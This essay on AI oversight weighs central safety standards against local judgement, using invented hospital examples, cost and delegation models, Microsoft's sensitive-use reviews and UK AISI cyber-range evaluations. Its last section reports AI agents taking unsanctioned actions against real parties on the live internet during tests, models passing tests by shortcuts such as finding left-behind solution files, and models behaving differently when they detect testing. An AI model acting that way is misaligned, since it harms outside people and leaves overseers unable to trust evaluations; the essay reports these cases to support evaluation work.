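# Combining central safety standards with local judgement in AI oversight

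## What central standards and local judgement each contribute

Overseeing AI safety means finding out whether an AI system is safe to use and acting on the answer. An oversight body is a public or private organisation that examines AI systems for safety and can advise on their use, set conditions for it or stop it. It has two basic methods, standard evaluation and case review. A standard evaluation puts every system through the same procedure so that anyone can compare the results. In a case review, people who can weigh the particular facts examine one system in one use. Standard evaluations are cheap per system but can miss what matters in a particular place. Case review catches more of that, but it is slow and expensive, and two reviewers may disagree. Tax offices, police forces and schools have dealt with the same tension since long before AI existed, and most of the theory comes from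 studies of them.

The meaning of "oversight" varies. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use it for review after the event and for policy and governance, and use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use. An oversight body that can halt a system therefore also has a control role. They add that both methods require overseers to understand a system well enough to notice when it fails.

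### One test and two hospitals

An invented example, with invented figures, shows how much that understanding depends on the overseer's position. A national agency tests a general-purpose model, an AI model that people can direct to many different tasks, usually by written instructions. The agency has the model summarise 50,000 anonymised referral letters, which family doctors write when they send patients to specialists, and counts the summaries that leave out something the specialist needs. To pass, the model can produce at most three such summaries per hundred letters. It produces 2.1 per hundred and passes.

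Two hospitals then use it to summarise incoming referrals. Each is a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use. The European Union's AI Act defines the term in nearly the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). One hospital receives all its letters in the country's main language. The other serves patients in two languages, and 30% of its letters arrive in the second.

Suppose the model omits something important in 2% of main-language letters and 12% of second-language letters. Only 1% of the agency's test letters were in the second language, so the national omission rate was 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 12%, or about 2.1%. The one-language hospital's rate is about 2%. The bilingual hospital's rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12%, or 5%, which would fail the agency's pass mark.

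The test was run properly, though a careful agency would also have published a separate score for each language. Even then, the agency could not have known how many of the bilingual hospital's letters are in each language, or that specialists there decide who is urgent from the summary alone, while a nurse at the other hospital also reads the original letter. These are examples of local context, the facts about one place of use (people, language, law, staff, equipment, workflow) that change whether a system is safe there.

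The hospitals can also miss rare errors. Suppose that once in 10,000 letters the model attaches one patient's drug allergy to another patient. A hospital that handles 3,000 letters a year has roughly a three-in-four chance of going the whole year without seeing a case. The agency, with its 50,000 letters, should expect to see five. Neither hospital can tell whether a rival model would do better unless it pays to test that one too.

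### What a common test buys, and what it leaves out

Those numbers show most of the case for standardisation. Once the agency has designed the test, each further model costs little to examine, and one result serves every hospital in the country. Because every developer faces the same procedure, the results are comparable and no developer gets an easier examiner. The few people who know how to test such models can work in one place instead of being competed for by hundreds of hospitals. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) call for a similar arrangement for British policing and other public services. They want a coordinated national safety infrastructure that is independent of the police forces that buy the tools and has the authority to determine when responsible use is possible.

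The political scientist James C. Scott is known mainly as a critic of central schemes, but his essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) illustrates why they exist. A small road joins Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it leads to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road for the same reason. Several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. These names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher can't use them to find someone who is bleeding on "the Durham Road", so the state calls it Route 77. Official names help people who have to act in many places they don't know well. An agency that oversees AI in several hundred hospitals needs common standards for the same reason, because it is unfamiliar with nearly all of them.

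When a central scheme leaves something out, the effects may take a long time to show. Scott's main example in the essay is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials came to see a forest as a yearly yield of timber. Foresters measured that yield and then replanted to suit the measurement, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. For nearly a century the yields were steady and cheap, so the policy looked excellent by the one measure officials had chosen. But the new forests were more vulnerable to disease and storms, and they lacked the undergrowth, insects and birds that had built the soil, so growth eventually declined steeply.

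People also change their behaviour in response to how they are measured. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate a building's size by walking round it. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, and Scott says the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. An AI developer who knows what a safety test measures has a similar reason to design the system around those measurements.

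Schwartz and Waters (2026) observe in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that standard AI tests remove as noise the differences in how people phrase requests, work around a tool or misread its output, although these differences often determine whether a deployment works. A manager who sees an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of outputs containing invented claims) cannot tell from it what those errors are or whom they affect. Even a centrally measured score depends on how the tester sets up the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

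Direct evidence shows that AI systems can score well on benchmarks and still produce poor results in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, found this gap in 28 deployments across education, healthcare, software engineering and law. Their findings establish that it occurs in quite different fields, but not how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

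Relins and Birks explain why general-purpose models make the problem worse. Older AI tools did one job, such as matching two photographs of a face. The job was the same everywhere, so a finding about a tool in one police force was useful evidence about it in the next. Building each tool also took labelled data and specialist engineers, which kept the number of tools low enough for auditors to keep up. With a general-purpose model, a new use requires only a written prompt. The same model can draft an email and assess a child-protection referral, and much of this work has no agreed standard for a correct answer. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces should pause operational use until adequate evidence exists.

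That conclusion is easier to accept for some tasks than for others. Omissions from a referral letter can be counted, at least roughly, whereas the quality of an intelligence assessment is mostly a matter of opinion. Still, Relins and Birks point out that a summary can mislead through what it stresses and what it plays down, even when every statement in it is correct, and this applies to the hospitals too.

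### Knowledge on the spot

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses the Greek word *mētis* for what central schemes miss, the practical skill that comes only from experience. Its standard example is planting maize. According to legend, Native Americans told European settlers in New England to plant it when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear, a rule that follows the local spring in each field. A farmer's almanac would instead give a date, perhaps 20 May. A date that is right for the valleys is wrong for the hills, and a publisher who fears blame for a lost crop will choose a late date, which wastes good growing days.

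The oak-leaf rule also works wherever there are oaks and squirrels, because it specifies what the farmer should look at without fixing the answer in advance. A central standard can take the same form.

Local knowledge matters even where a written procedure seems to cover everything. Scott points to the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every regulation exactly and production slows drastically, because the rules depend on habits that nobody wrote down. In the hospital example, the nurse who reads the original letter alongside the summary may do so only from habit. If a manager reassigns the nurse to save time, the hospital loses a safeguard without any record of the loss.

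Scott does not argue from this against all planning. He concedes that local practice often involves domination and exclusion. Farmers who experiment in their own fields lack proper controls, may draw false conclusions and cannot see what only a laboratory can reveal. Similarly, a hospital that never encounters the one-in-10,000 error cannot learn about it from its own cases.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the other classic account, is less flattering to local staff. Lipsky, a political scientist, studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who all have wide discretion, meaning freedom to decide a case by judgement instead of a fixed rule. His central claim is that their combined decisions are public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. He thought such discretion nearly impossible to remove, because many situations are too complicated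 for a set procedure and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Adding more rules does not remove it either. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could only apply them selectively.

But these officials never have enough time or money for the cases in front of them, so they take shortcuts, sorting people into types and treating them accordingly. At best this is fair enough, and at worst it turns into favouritism and stereotyping. Local judgement can therefore involve less attention to each case than people imagine. A hospital safety officer with forty AI tools to review will also start sorting them by type, and will then quite likely replace the national standard with an unwritten one that nobody else knows.

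Lipsky describes reformers as alternating between central standards and local judgement. Some health planners wrote a fixed format so that untrained ambulance dispatchers could recognise emergencies. At about the same time, others wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with health professionals who would be more sensitive to patients' problems.

The opposing worry is that discretion lets officials treat similar cases differently. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued that injustice is greatest where rules give little or no guidance, because officials can then decide on the basis of emotion or political favour. Davis wanted officials to confine discretion with rules, structure it by being open about how they decide, and check it through supervision and review. The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) reviewed the book and found the proposals reasonable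 but unsupported by evidence. Davis had no before-and-after studies showing that more rules led to more justice, and he gave no method for finding the "optimum degree" of constraint that he recommended. Reiss added that rules also create openings for arbitrary choice.

Reiss also pointed out that discrimination is often impossible to prove from one person's case and much easier to show across a group. A reviewer at the bilingual hospital could examine a missed diagnosis carefully, find an ordinary slip, and never learn that second-language patients suffer such slips six times as often. Finding that pattern takes many cases recorded in the same way. According to Schwartz and Waters, local AI studies tend to lack such records. Pilots and usability tests are rich in detail but rarely share a structure, so nobody can compare one site with another. Schwartz and Waters propose large trials that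 observe people using AI in realistic conditions and turn the observations into common indicators. The plan is sensible, but they are still building the programme.

### Who writes the standard, who gathers the facts, who decides

Arguments about central and local oversight often run three choices together. Someone has to write the standard, for instance that three omissions per hundred letters is the limit. Someone has to gather the facts about a system in use. And someone has to decide whether the use may go ahead. A system can centralise any one of these and leave the others local. In the hospital example the possibilities include these:

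| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Gathers the facts | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| National approval | Agency | Agency, in its own test | Agency |
| Local check under a national standard | Agency | Each hospital, on its own letters | Each hospital |
| Central decision on local facts | Agency | Each hospital | Agency |
| Stationed inspector | Agency | Agency's inspector, at the hospital | Agency |
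| Fully local review | Each hospital | Each hospital | Each hospital |

European law already has separate names for several of these roles. The definitions on the European Commission's page distinguish harmonised standards, the conformity assessment bodies that test, certify and inspect, and the market surveillance authorities that monitor products on sale. They also include a system's "specific context and conditions of use" in its intended purpose, but the provider, usually the developer, specifies that context. The bilingual hospital would therefore depend on the developer having considered settings like its own.

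The three roles overlap. Whoever writes the standard largely determines which facts are collected, as when French assessors counted windows, and whoever collects those facts has some control over the decision. Scott's essay cites the film *Witness*, in which a detective looking for an Amish boy gets nowhere without a local guide, and notes that the guide can manipulate an outsider who has no other way to find his bearings. A hospital that likes its cheap new tool could similarly send the agency a flattering sample of letters. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes that organisations write down the context of use before any evaluation begins, which would at least make a convenient omission easier to spot later. However, its worked example is hypothetical, and the paper itself calls for trials under real limits of time, staff and budget.

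Following the oak-leaf pattern, the agency could separate the roles with a standard such as "Check 200 of your own recent letters in each language you serve, and do not rely on the summaries in any language where more than six have an important omission." The rule is the same everywhere. The bilingual hospital could expect about 24 omissions in its second-language sample, so it would stop using summaries for letters in that language and probably keep them for the rest. This takes little discretion and gives patients in both languages the same protection. A sample of 200 is too small to reliably distinguish two omissions per hundred from three, but it is large enough to detect a rate of twelve.

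The weakness of local checking is the labour it requires. Somebody at the bilingual hospital has to read 400 letters against their summaries, and do it again when the model changes. Many deployers do not do even basic checks. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do.

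## When to use a fixed rule, a local decision or an expert review

Few hospitals can spare the staff for repeated local checks, and a national agency can't send experts to every hospital, so overseers have to choose which questions get close attention. They can settle a question once with a fixed rule, leave it to local staff, or pay experts to examine the case. Economists have built simple models of this choice. Simple arithmetic also shows what happens when an overseer uses a quick screen to decide which cases the experts see.

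### When a rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes two kinds of legal command by when somebody works out what they require. A rule settles this before anyone acts, as in "drive no faster than 50". A standard leaves it to whoever judges the case afterwards, as in "drive at a reasonable speed". These terms can be confusing in AI oversight, because most people would call a limit of three omissions per hundred letters a standard, but in Kaplow's sense it is a rule. Kaplow's kind of standard, more clearly called an "open standard", would be "summaries must be good enough for safe referral".

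A rule costs more to write, since its authors have to investigate in advance, including situations that may never come up. An open standard costs more to apply, because every hospital has to work out what it means and every reviewer has to decide afresh. With W for the cost of writing and C for the cost per case, the total for n cases is W + C × n under either form. The two totals are equal when

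n = (W of the rule − W of the open standard) ÷ (C of the open standard − C of the rule).

Suppose a rule costs €2,000,000 to write and €100 per case, and an open standard costs €200,000 to write and €1,000 per case. The rule costs €1,800,000 more to write but saves €900 per case, so the two cost the same at 2,000 cases (€2,200,000 each). The open standard is far cheaper for 500 cases (€700,000 against €2,050,000), but the rule is far cheaper for 10,000 cases (€3,000,000 against €10,200,000).

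Those 2,000 cases have to arrive before the rule becomes outdated. If new models make it obsolete, the agency must pay for another version, whereas the standard "good enough for safe referral" can stay as it is. Each replacement needs about 2,222 cases of its own (2,000,000 ÷ 900) to recover its cost. Referral summaries across several hundred hospitals might supply that many, but a tool used by only a dozen specialist centres probably won't.

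Wrong decisions also cost money. Suppose the rule gets 5% of cases wrong, reviewers get 2% wrong, and a wrong decision costs €10,000 on average. The rule's mistakes then cost €300 more per case than the reviewers' mistakes, which cuts its saving from €900 to €600 and raises the break-even point to 3,000 cases. If a wrong decision costs €30,000, the saving disappears and the rule never recovers the cost of writing it. High stakes favour expert review in this calculation only because the experts make fewer mistakes, so somebody has to check that they do.

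Varied cases don't always need an open standard, because a rule can be detailed enough to treat them differently. Kaplow warns against confusing how much detail a command contains with when somebody supplies that detail, and repeats the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). If an agency sets a separate limit for each language, its rule is more detailed than a single national limit, but the agency still settles it in advance. So when a rule misses a local difference that turns up in many places, the easiest fix may be a better rule.

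In Kaplow's analysis, people can also find out more easily what a rule requires of them, so they are more likely to follow it. A hospital choosing between two products, for example, needs to know what the agency will accept before it signs the contract. This reasoning assumes that people are fairly rational. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, drops that assumption and argues that the comparison is incomplete without evidence on how people actually behave. A manager might, for example, treat a limit of three omissions as permission to stop improving once omissions fall to three.

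Kaplow's comparison also works best when the overseer can learn the facts of a case by paying for an investigation. But when hospitals use AI, the people who know the facts often have a stake in the decision.

### Whether to let the hospital decide

Suppose staff at every hospital check some of the AI summaries against the original letters. The right number to check out of every hundred depends on the hospital's languages, its staff and how its specialists use the summaries. Across the country, the right number averages ten with a variance of 9, so a typical hospital's right number is about three away from ten. Models of this kind usually score a decision by its squared error, so missing the right number by four counts sixteen times as much as missing it by one.

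If the agency orders every hospital to re-read ten, the expected squared error is simply the variance of local needs, 9.

If a local reviewer chooses the number, the choice will differ from the right one by a bias (the reviewer's average error, perhaps because re-reading takes up staff time) plus noise (scatter from one decision to the next). The square of that difference is bias² + 2 × bias × noise + noise². The middle term averages out to zero because the noise does, which leaves

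expected squared error = bias² + variance of the noise.

A reviewer with a bias of 1 and a noise variance of 4 has an expected error of 5, which is lower than the uniform rule's. If the bias is 2 and the noise variance is 6.25, the expected error is 10.25, and the uniform rule does better even though the reviewer knows the hospital.

The comparison depends as much on the hospitals as on the reviewers. If a country's hospitals are nearly alike, with a variance of 2, even the better reviewer does more harm than the rule. It also matters whether a reviewer's fault is noise or bias. If two reviewers of the worse kind decide independently and the hospital averages their answers, the noise variance halves and the error falls to about 7.1, which is lower than the rule's. But if the reviewers share a bias, adding more of them can't bring the error below 4.

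The agency could also keep the decision and ask hospitals to report their circumstances. If the reports account for 60% of the variance in local needs, the agency can adjust for that part, leaving 40% of 9, or 3.6. This is the best result so far, but it requires hospitals to report honestly.

### Why self-interested reports lose detail

Suppose a hospital knows exactly how many it should re-read but would prefer to re-read one fewer, because the work is tedious and expensive. If the right number is twelve, it reports eleven. If the agency expects this and adds one, the hospital reports ten, and so on, until the agency cannot believe any exact figure. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in 1982 and found that only coarse reports, such as a range, are credible.

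If the right numbers are spread evenly from about 4.8 to 15.2, which gives the variance of 9, the most a hospital can credibly report is whether its number is above or below 12. The agency assigns the middle of each range, 8.4 to the low group and 13.6 to the high group. A hospital whose right number is 13 would like 12, but it has no reason to lie because 12 is closer to 13.6 than to 8.4. With any finer set of categories, some hospitals would gain by understating. The table gives the expected squared error when the hospital knows its needs perfectly and the reports are as informative as possible.

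| How many too few the hospital wants to re-read | Hospital decides | Agency decides on the hospital's report | Same number for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The best reports from a hospital with a bias of 1 capture 64% of local variance, so reports that capture 60% are close to the ceiling. With a bias of 2, the best reports capture 31%, and with a bias of 3 they are worthless. In the first two rows, the agency would do better to let the hospital decide, because the hospital's own decision shifts the answer only by its bias, while reporting to a sceptical agency also loses most of the detail.

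*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a manager should let a better-informed subordinate decide, instead of asking for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the manager's uncertainty. In the example, the agency's uncertainty is the variance of 9, so the agency is more willing to tolerate a biased local decision when hospitals vary more.

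The table leaves out noise, which can reverse the result. If the reviewer with a bias of 1 also has a noise variance of 4, their error when deciding alone is 5. If the noise comes from erratic decisions and the agency decides consistently, the agency has a lower error of 3.25, even when it relies on coarse reports. But if the noise comes from misreading the local facts, the reports will contain the same mistakes.

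Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off than delegating completely, except when the conflict of interest is extreme. Safety regulators generally want a veto, and they have good reasons not to give it up because of this model alone. The model uses squared error, which penalises re-reading too many letters as much as re-reading too few, whereas patients are harmed mainly by too few. Many oversight decisions are also yes or no. *Accept or reject* models such decisions and finds that an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome from asking for a recommendation as from delegating. A more biased adviser gets more bad projects accepted.

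An agency can also improve the reports it receives. In the models above, nobody can verify a report, but an agency that re-reads fifty of a hospital's letters can catch an overly favourable report. It can also change who passes the information on. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior official with the opposite bias, and for some conflicts of interest this works better than delegation. Similarly, a hospital's report might go through a patient-safety officer who leans towards caution.

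The agency can also hand over part of the decision. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that sharing control can make the informed side's reports more useful when the two parts of the decision are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a hospital might choose how much checking to do while the agency decides how widely the hospital may use the tool. When the parts are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

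So far each hospital's decision has affected only its own patients. If two hospitals exchange patients, "urgent" should mean the same in both hospitals' summaries. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When does coordination require centralization?*, add this need for coordination to the model. They study a company with two divisions. Each division loses profit equal to the squared gap between its decision and its local conditions, plus the squared gap between the two divisions' decisions multiplied by a weight for the importance of coordination. If that weight is large enough and the managers care enough about their own division at the other's expense, an independent headquarters should make the decisions.

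Alonso and colleagues also find that managers reveal more to an independent headquarters than to each other. A headquarters that observes nothing directly can therefore know more about local circumstances than the managers do. For AI oversight, this supports central decisions on things hospitals need to have in common, such as the meaning of an urgency label, but gives little reason to decide centrally how many letters each hospital re-reads.

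### Sorting cases for expert review

Experts cannot review every case, so an oversight body needs a sorting rule to decide which cases get only a standard check and which go to an expert. Suppose deployers register 100,000 uses of AI, of which 1%, or 1,000, are unsafe. The body screens them all with a short questionnaire, which flags 90% of the unsafe uses and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

The screen produces 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, 5,850 in total. Although the screen sounds accurate, only about 15% of its flags are right, because safe uses are much more common than unsafe ones. If the experts can review 2,000 flags, chosen at random, they find about 308 unsafe uses (2,000 ÷ 5,850 × 900).

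The screen is still worth having, because without it, 2,000 reviews drawn from all 100,000 uses would find 20 unsafe ones. But 592 unsafe uses remain among the flagged cases that nobody has reviewed, and another 100 were never flagged. The body also has to decide whether the 3,850 flagged uses in the queue may run while they await review. Allowing them would let the 592 unsafe uses run, while holding them would delay about 3,258 safe ones.

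| Change | Flags | Unsafe uses found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,850 | 308 |
| Screen catches 95% of unsafe uses | 5,900 | 322 |
| Screen wrongly flags 2.5% of safe uses | 3,375 | 533 |
| Screen wrongly flags 1% of safe uses | 1,890 | 900 |
| 4,000 reviews instead of 2,000 | 5,850 | 615 |
| 200 of the 2,000 reviews go to unflagged uses | 5,850 | 277 |

Catching more unsafe uses hardly helps when the screen already flags more than the experts can review, because the extra flags just join the queue. Cutting false alarms helps far more. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the experts can review every flag and have time left over. Ranking the flags would also help. If the screen's 2,000 most worrying flags contained half of the unsafe uses it had flagged, the experts would find 450 unsafe uses instead of 308.

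Extra reviewers find more unsafe uses at a steady rate until every flagged use has been reviewed. At €1,000 a review, as in the example of the open standard, finding each unsafe use among the flags costs €6,500. After 5,850 reviews, the experts have found all 900 unsafe uses among the flags, and they then need about 940 reviews of unflagged uses to find one more. These figures assume that reviewers always recognise an unsafe use. If they miss one in five, they find 246 unsafe uses instead of the original 308, and real reviewers also disagree with one another.

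Random checks of unflagged uses show how many unsafe uses the screen misses. Reviews of flagged cases show only how many flags are false, so without the random checks nobody would know whether the screen catches 90% of unsafe uses or 50%. Moving 200 reviews from flagged to unflagged uses gives up about 31 finds, and the random checks will probably produce none.

Even so, 200 checks are too few. If the screen caught only half of the unsafe uses, 200 random checks would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of those it missed. Checks work better when the missed cases are concentrated in certain types of use and the body samples each type separately. For example, if all 100 missed cases were among 2,000 administrative tools, 60 random checks of those tools would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sixty checks spread across all unflagged uses would have about a 6% chance.

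### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has run a sorting system for its own AI work since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees must submit a system for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could
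- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alarm could
- restrict people's human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public places could.

These triggers describe effects on people rather than types of software, but in practice a product's capability can be enough to trigger a review. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings inside a customer's office software, went to review because it acts on the user's behalf.

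Microsoft also has fixed rules for cases that need less thought. It bars deploying outside AI applications for what it calls restricted uses. Ordinary generative AI products go through a lighter review, in which employees answer a few factual questions and software assigns the matching requirements. Experts mainly judge the cases between these two. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) adds a class of "unsupported" uses, which the system was not designed or evaluated for or which the company advises customers to avoid.

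Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page that uses some older committee names, describes how the company handles reported cases. An employee reports a case through a central tool, which sends it to a local "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who links product teams with the central office. The Champ gathers the facts, assesses the likely effects in a guided process and looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is no such guidance, or the case needs more expertise, it goes to a working group of specialists. The hardest cases can go on to a senior committee, and top management decides those that are both new and high-impact.

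The page's example is a police agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around. The working group considered each use separately. It refused the traffic stops because the technology made too many harmful mistakes in uncontrolled settings, and the agency dropped the idea. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on condition that people kept control, staff received training and the agency came back to the group before extending the system. A general rule on face recognition would have had to allow or forbid all three uses.

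Today a central team whose backgrounds include engineering, law and social science does the reviews, with support from a panel of specialists in fields such as human rights and security. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that a review ends in requirements that often go beyond the company's general ones. One review covered Smart Impression, which drafts the concluding section of a radiologist's report. The main danger was that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings, so the feature is off by default and a radiologist must sign off each draft before it can enter a patient's record.

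By the end of Smart Impression's public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with minor edits or none. These figures are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because a busy radiologist can accept a flawed draft.

A review can also identify missing context that a test of finished answers would not catch. Before releasing Copilot Health, which answers people's medical questions, Microsoft identified the risk that users would leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, so the product team had the system ask follow-up questions.

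The central team handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases from July 2025 to June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019. In the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review. More than 30% of the sensitive-use cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer. These figures don't include cases that employees should have reported but didn't, like the 100 unflagged uses in the example. The reviewers also work for the company that sells the products, so the system is better evidence that sorting is workable at this scale than that it catches the cases it should.

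### When the stakes depend on who reads the output

A list of triggers works only if somebody can tell in advance which uses matter. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses relies on a similar assumption. Relins and Birks argue that people often can't tell in advance when large organisations use general-purpose AI. Summarising an incident report may seem like clerical work, but the stakes are higher if a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about a vulnerable person. A tool that sorts incoming reports can also seem routine, but it causes harm if it repeatedly gives low priority to a type of crime that mostly affects one group. In both examples, the stakes depend on how the output is used, even though the software stays the same.

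If they are right, a screen's misses will be concentrated among the tools that everyone has classed as administrative, as in the example of the 2,000 tools above. An overseer who reviews only flagged cases would never see these misses.

Microsoft's triggers partly meet this objection, because they cover foreseeable use and misuse. But the employee who fills in the form has to foresee how a supervisor will use the output. A better form would include questions about who will read the output, what they will use it to decide, and whether they will also see the original. Most organisations could answer these on the day they start using a tool. The bilingual hospital could have reported that its specialists judge urgency from the summary alone, which would have been enough to send the tool for expert review.

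The answers go out of date, though, when a nurse moves to another ward or a supervisor discovers that the summaries save time. The 2022 version of Microsoft's internal standard, since rewritten, required teams to recheck their systems against the sensitive-use definitions at least once a year. That may be often enough for a conventional product, but a year is a long time between checks on a general-purpose model, because an officer can create a new use by typing a new instruction.

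An overseer could instead have staff pick sixty summaries at random and trace each one to the last person who relied on it. If one summary in twenty influences a decision about a vulnerable person, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Staff can do this in days without first working out which tools are dangerous, but they need records of who opened each summary, which many organisations may not keep.

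A police force could also allow AI summaries for filing but require anyone deciding whether to escalate a concern to open the original report. As long as people obey it, this rule fixes how much depends on a summary. Relins and Birks are sceptical of human checks on AI analysis because checking an analysis properly means redoing it, which removes the time saved. Their objection is strong for a summary of a thousand documents but much weaker for a two-page incident report, which a supervisor can read in full.

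Relins and Birks propose treating all policing as high-stakes. But if every use is flagged for review, the flag no longer helps reviewers choose which ones to check. Reviewers with time for 2,000 of 100,000 uses would again find 20 unsafe ones. Relins and Birks also don't expect experts to solve the problem, because they think there are no agreed criteria or methods yet for judging general-purpose models in police work. They can accept the queue for review because they want a pause anyway, but safe and useful tools would have to wait too.

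One proposed rule sorts systems without requiring anyone to guess the stakes. It counts any system in which a general-purpose model performs even one step as general-purpose AI, however narrow the product looks. A buyer can find out from the supplier whether a product uses such a model before signing. Under the same proposal, forces should prefer a purpose-built tool where one is feasible. The rule would flag many harmless products, which is the worse kind of error in the sorting example, so it would work better for assigning a basic set of local checks than for selecting cases for expert review.

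The hardest part of the objection is about the combined effect of many small uses. Suppose a force adopts fifty minor tools, each of which changes the outcome in 2 of every 10,000 cases. A reviewer could reasonably approve each one. If the tools affect different cases, together they change 1% of outcomes, and Relins and Birks warn that such influence is very hard to audit afterwards. Tracing sixty summaries from one tool would not reveal the combined effect, so the force would need a register of all its tools and a record of how it decided similar cases before adopting them.

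## Central tests of AI models and what they show about later use

Such records only begin once people are using a model. A central body can examine the model beforehand, and every later user can draw on the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023, does this for frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, and has studied more than 30 of them. Its hardest simulated company network, the subject of a December 2026 report, shows how a central evaluation works and how far its result applies elsewhere.

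### The steps of a central evaluation

Evaluators need access to a model before its release. Anyone can test a model already on sale, but by then it is too late to influence the release, and the public version refuses many of the requests a tester wants to try. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to examine models before deployment, according to an article by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a policy research centre. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

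Next, the evaluator chooses the risk to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends writing down a precise definition before picking a test. For example, "cyber ability" is too vague because a model may be good at finding a flaw in one program and bad at combining dozens of steps into an attack on a whole network. AISI wanted to know whether a model could take over a well-secured company network without human help.

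AISI used to adapt public hacking puzzles for its tests. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A model may also have seen the answers to public puzzles in training. AISI therefore began building its own simulated networks, or "cyber ranges". One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

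AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

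Models don't behave the same way every time, so evaluators run each task repeatedly. They also try different instructions, settings and tools, because a low score may only mean that the evaluator used the model badly. NAAIMES suggests experimenting on 70–80% of the test items and taking the reported score only from the rest, so that evaluators don't tailor these choices to the items that are scored.

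The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) that cheap supporting software then closed the gap.

Test runs can themselves be dangerous. In 2026 AISI ran one cyber-security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

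Scoring was simple for Zero Energy, because a model either gained control of the research systems or didn't. When the output is free text, evaluators often use another AI model as the judge. NAAIMES recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead testers to measure what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. Testers should also read the logs, because a model can pass by a shortcut, such as finding a solution file that a tester left behind, and may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested.

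Finally, the evaluator publishes the result with its margin of uncertainty, the model version, the settings and the state of the safeguards. Readers need all of these to judge whether the result applies to them.

### One expensive test, many cheap runs

GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

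Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of twelve in a row. But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again.

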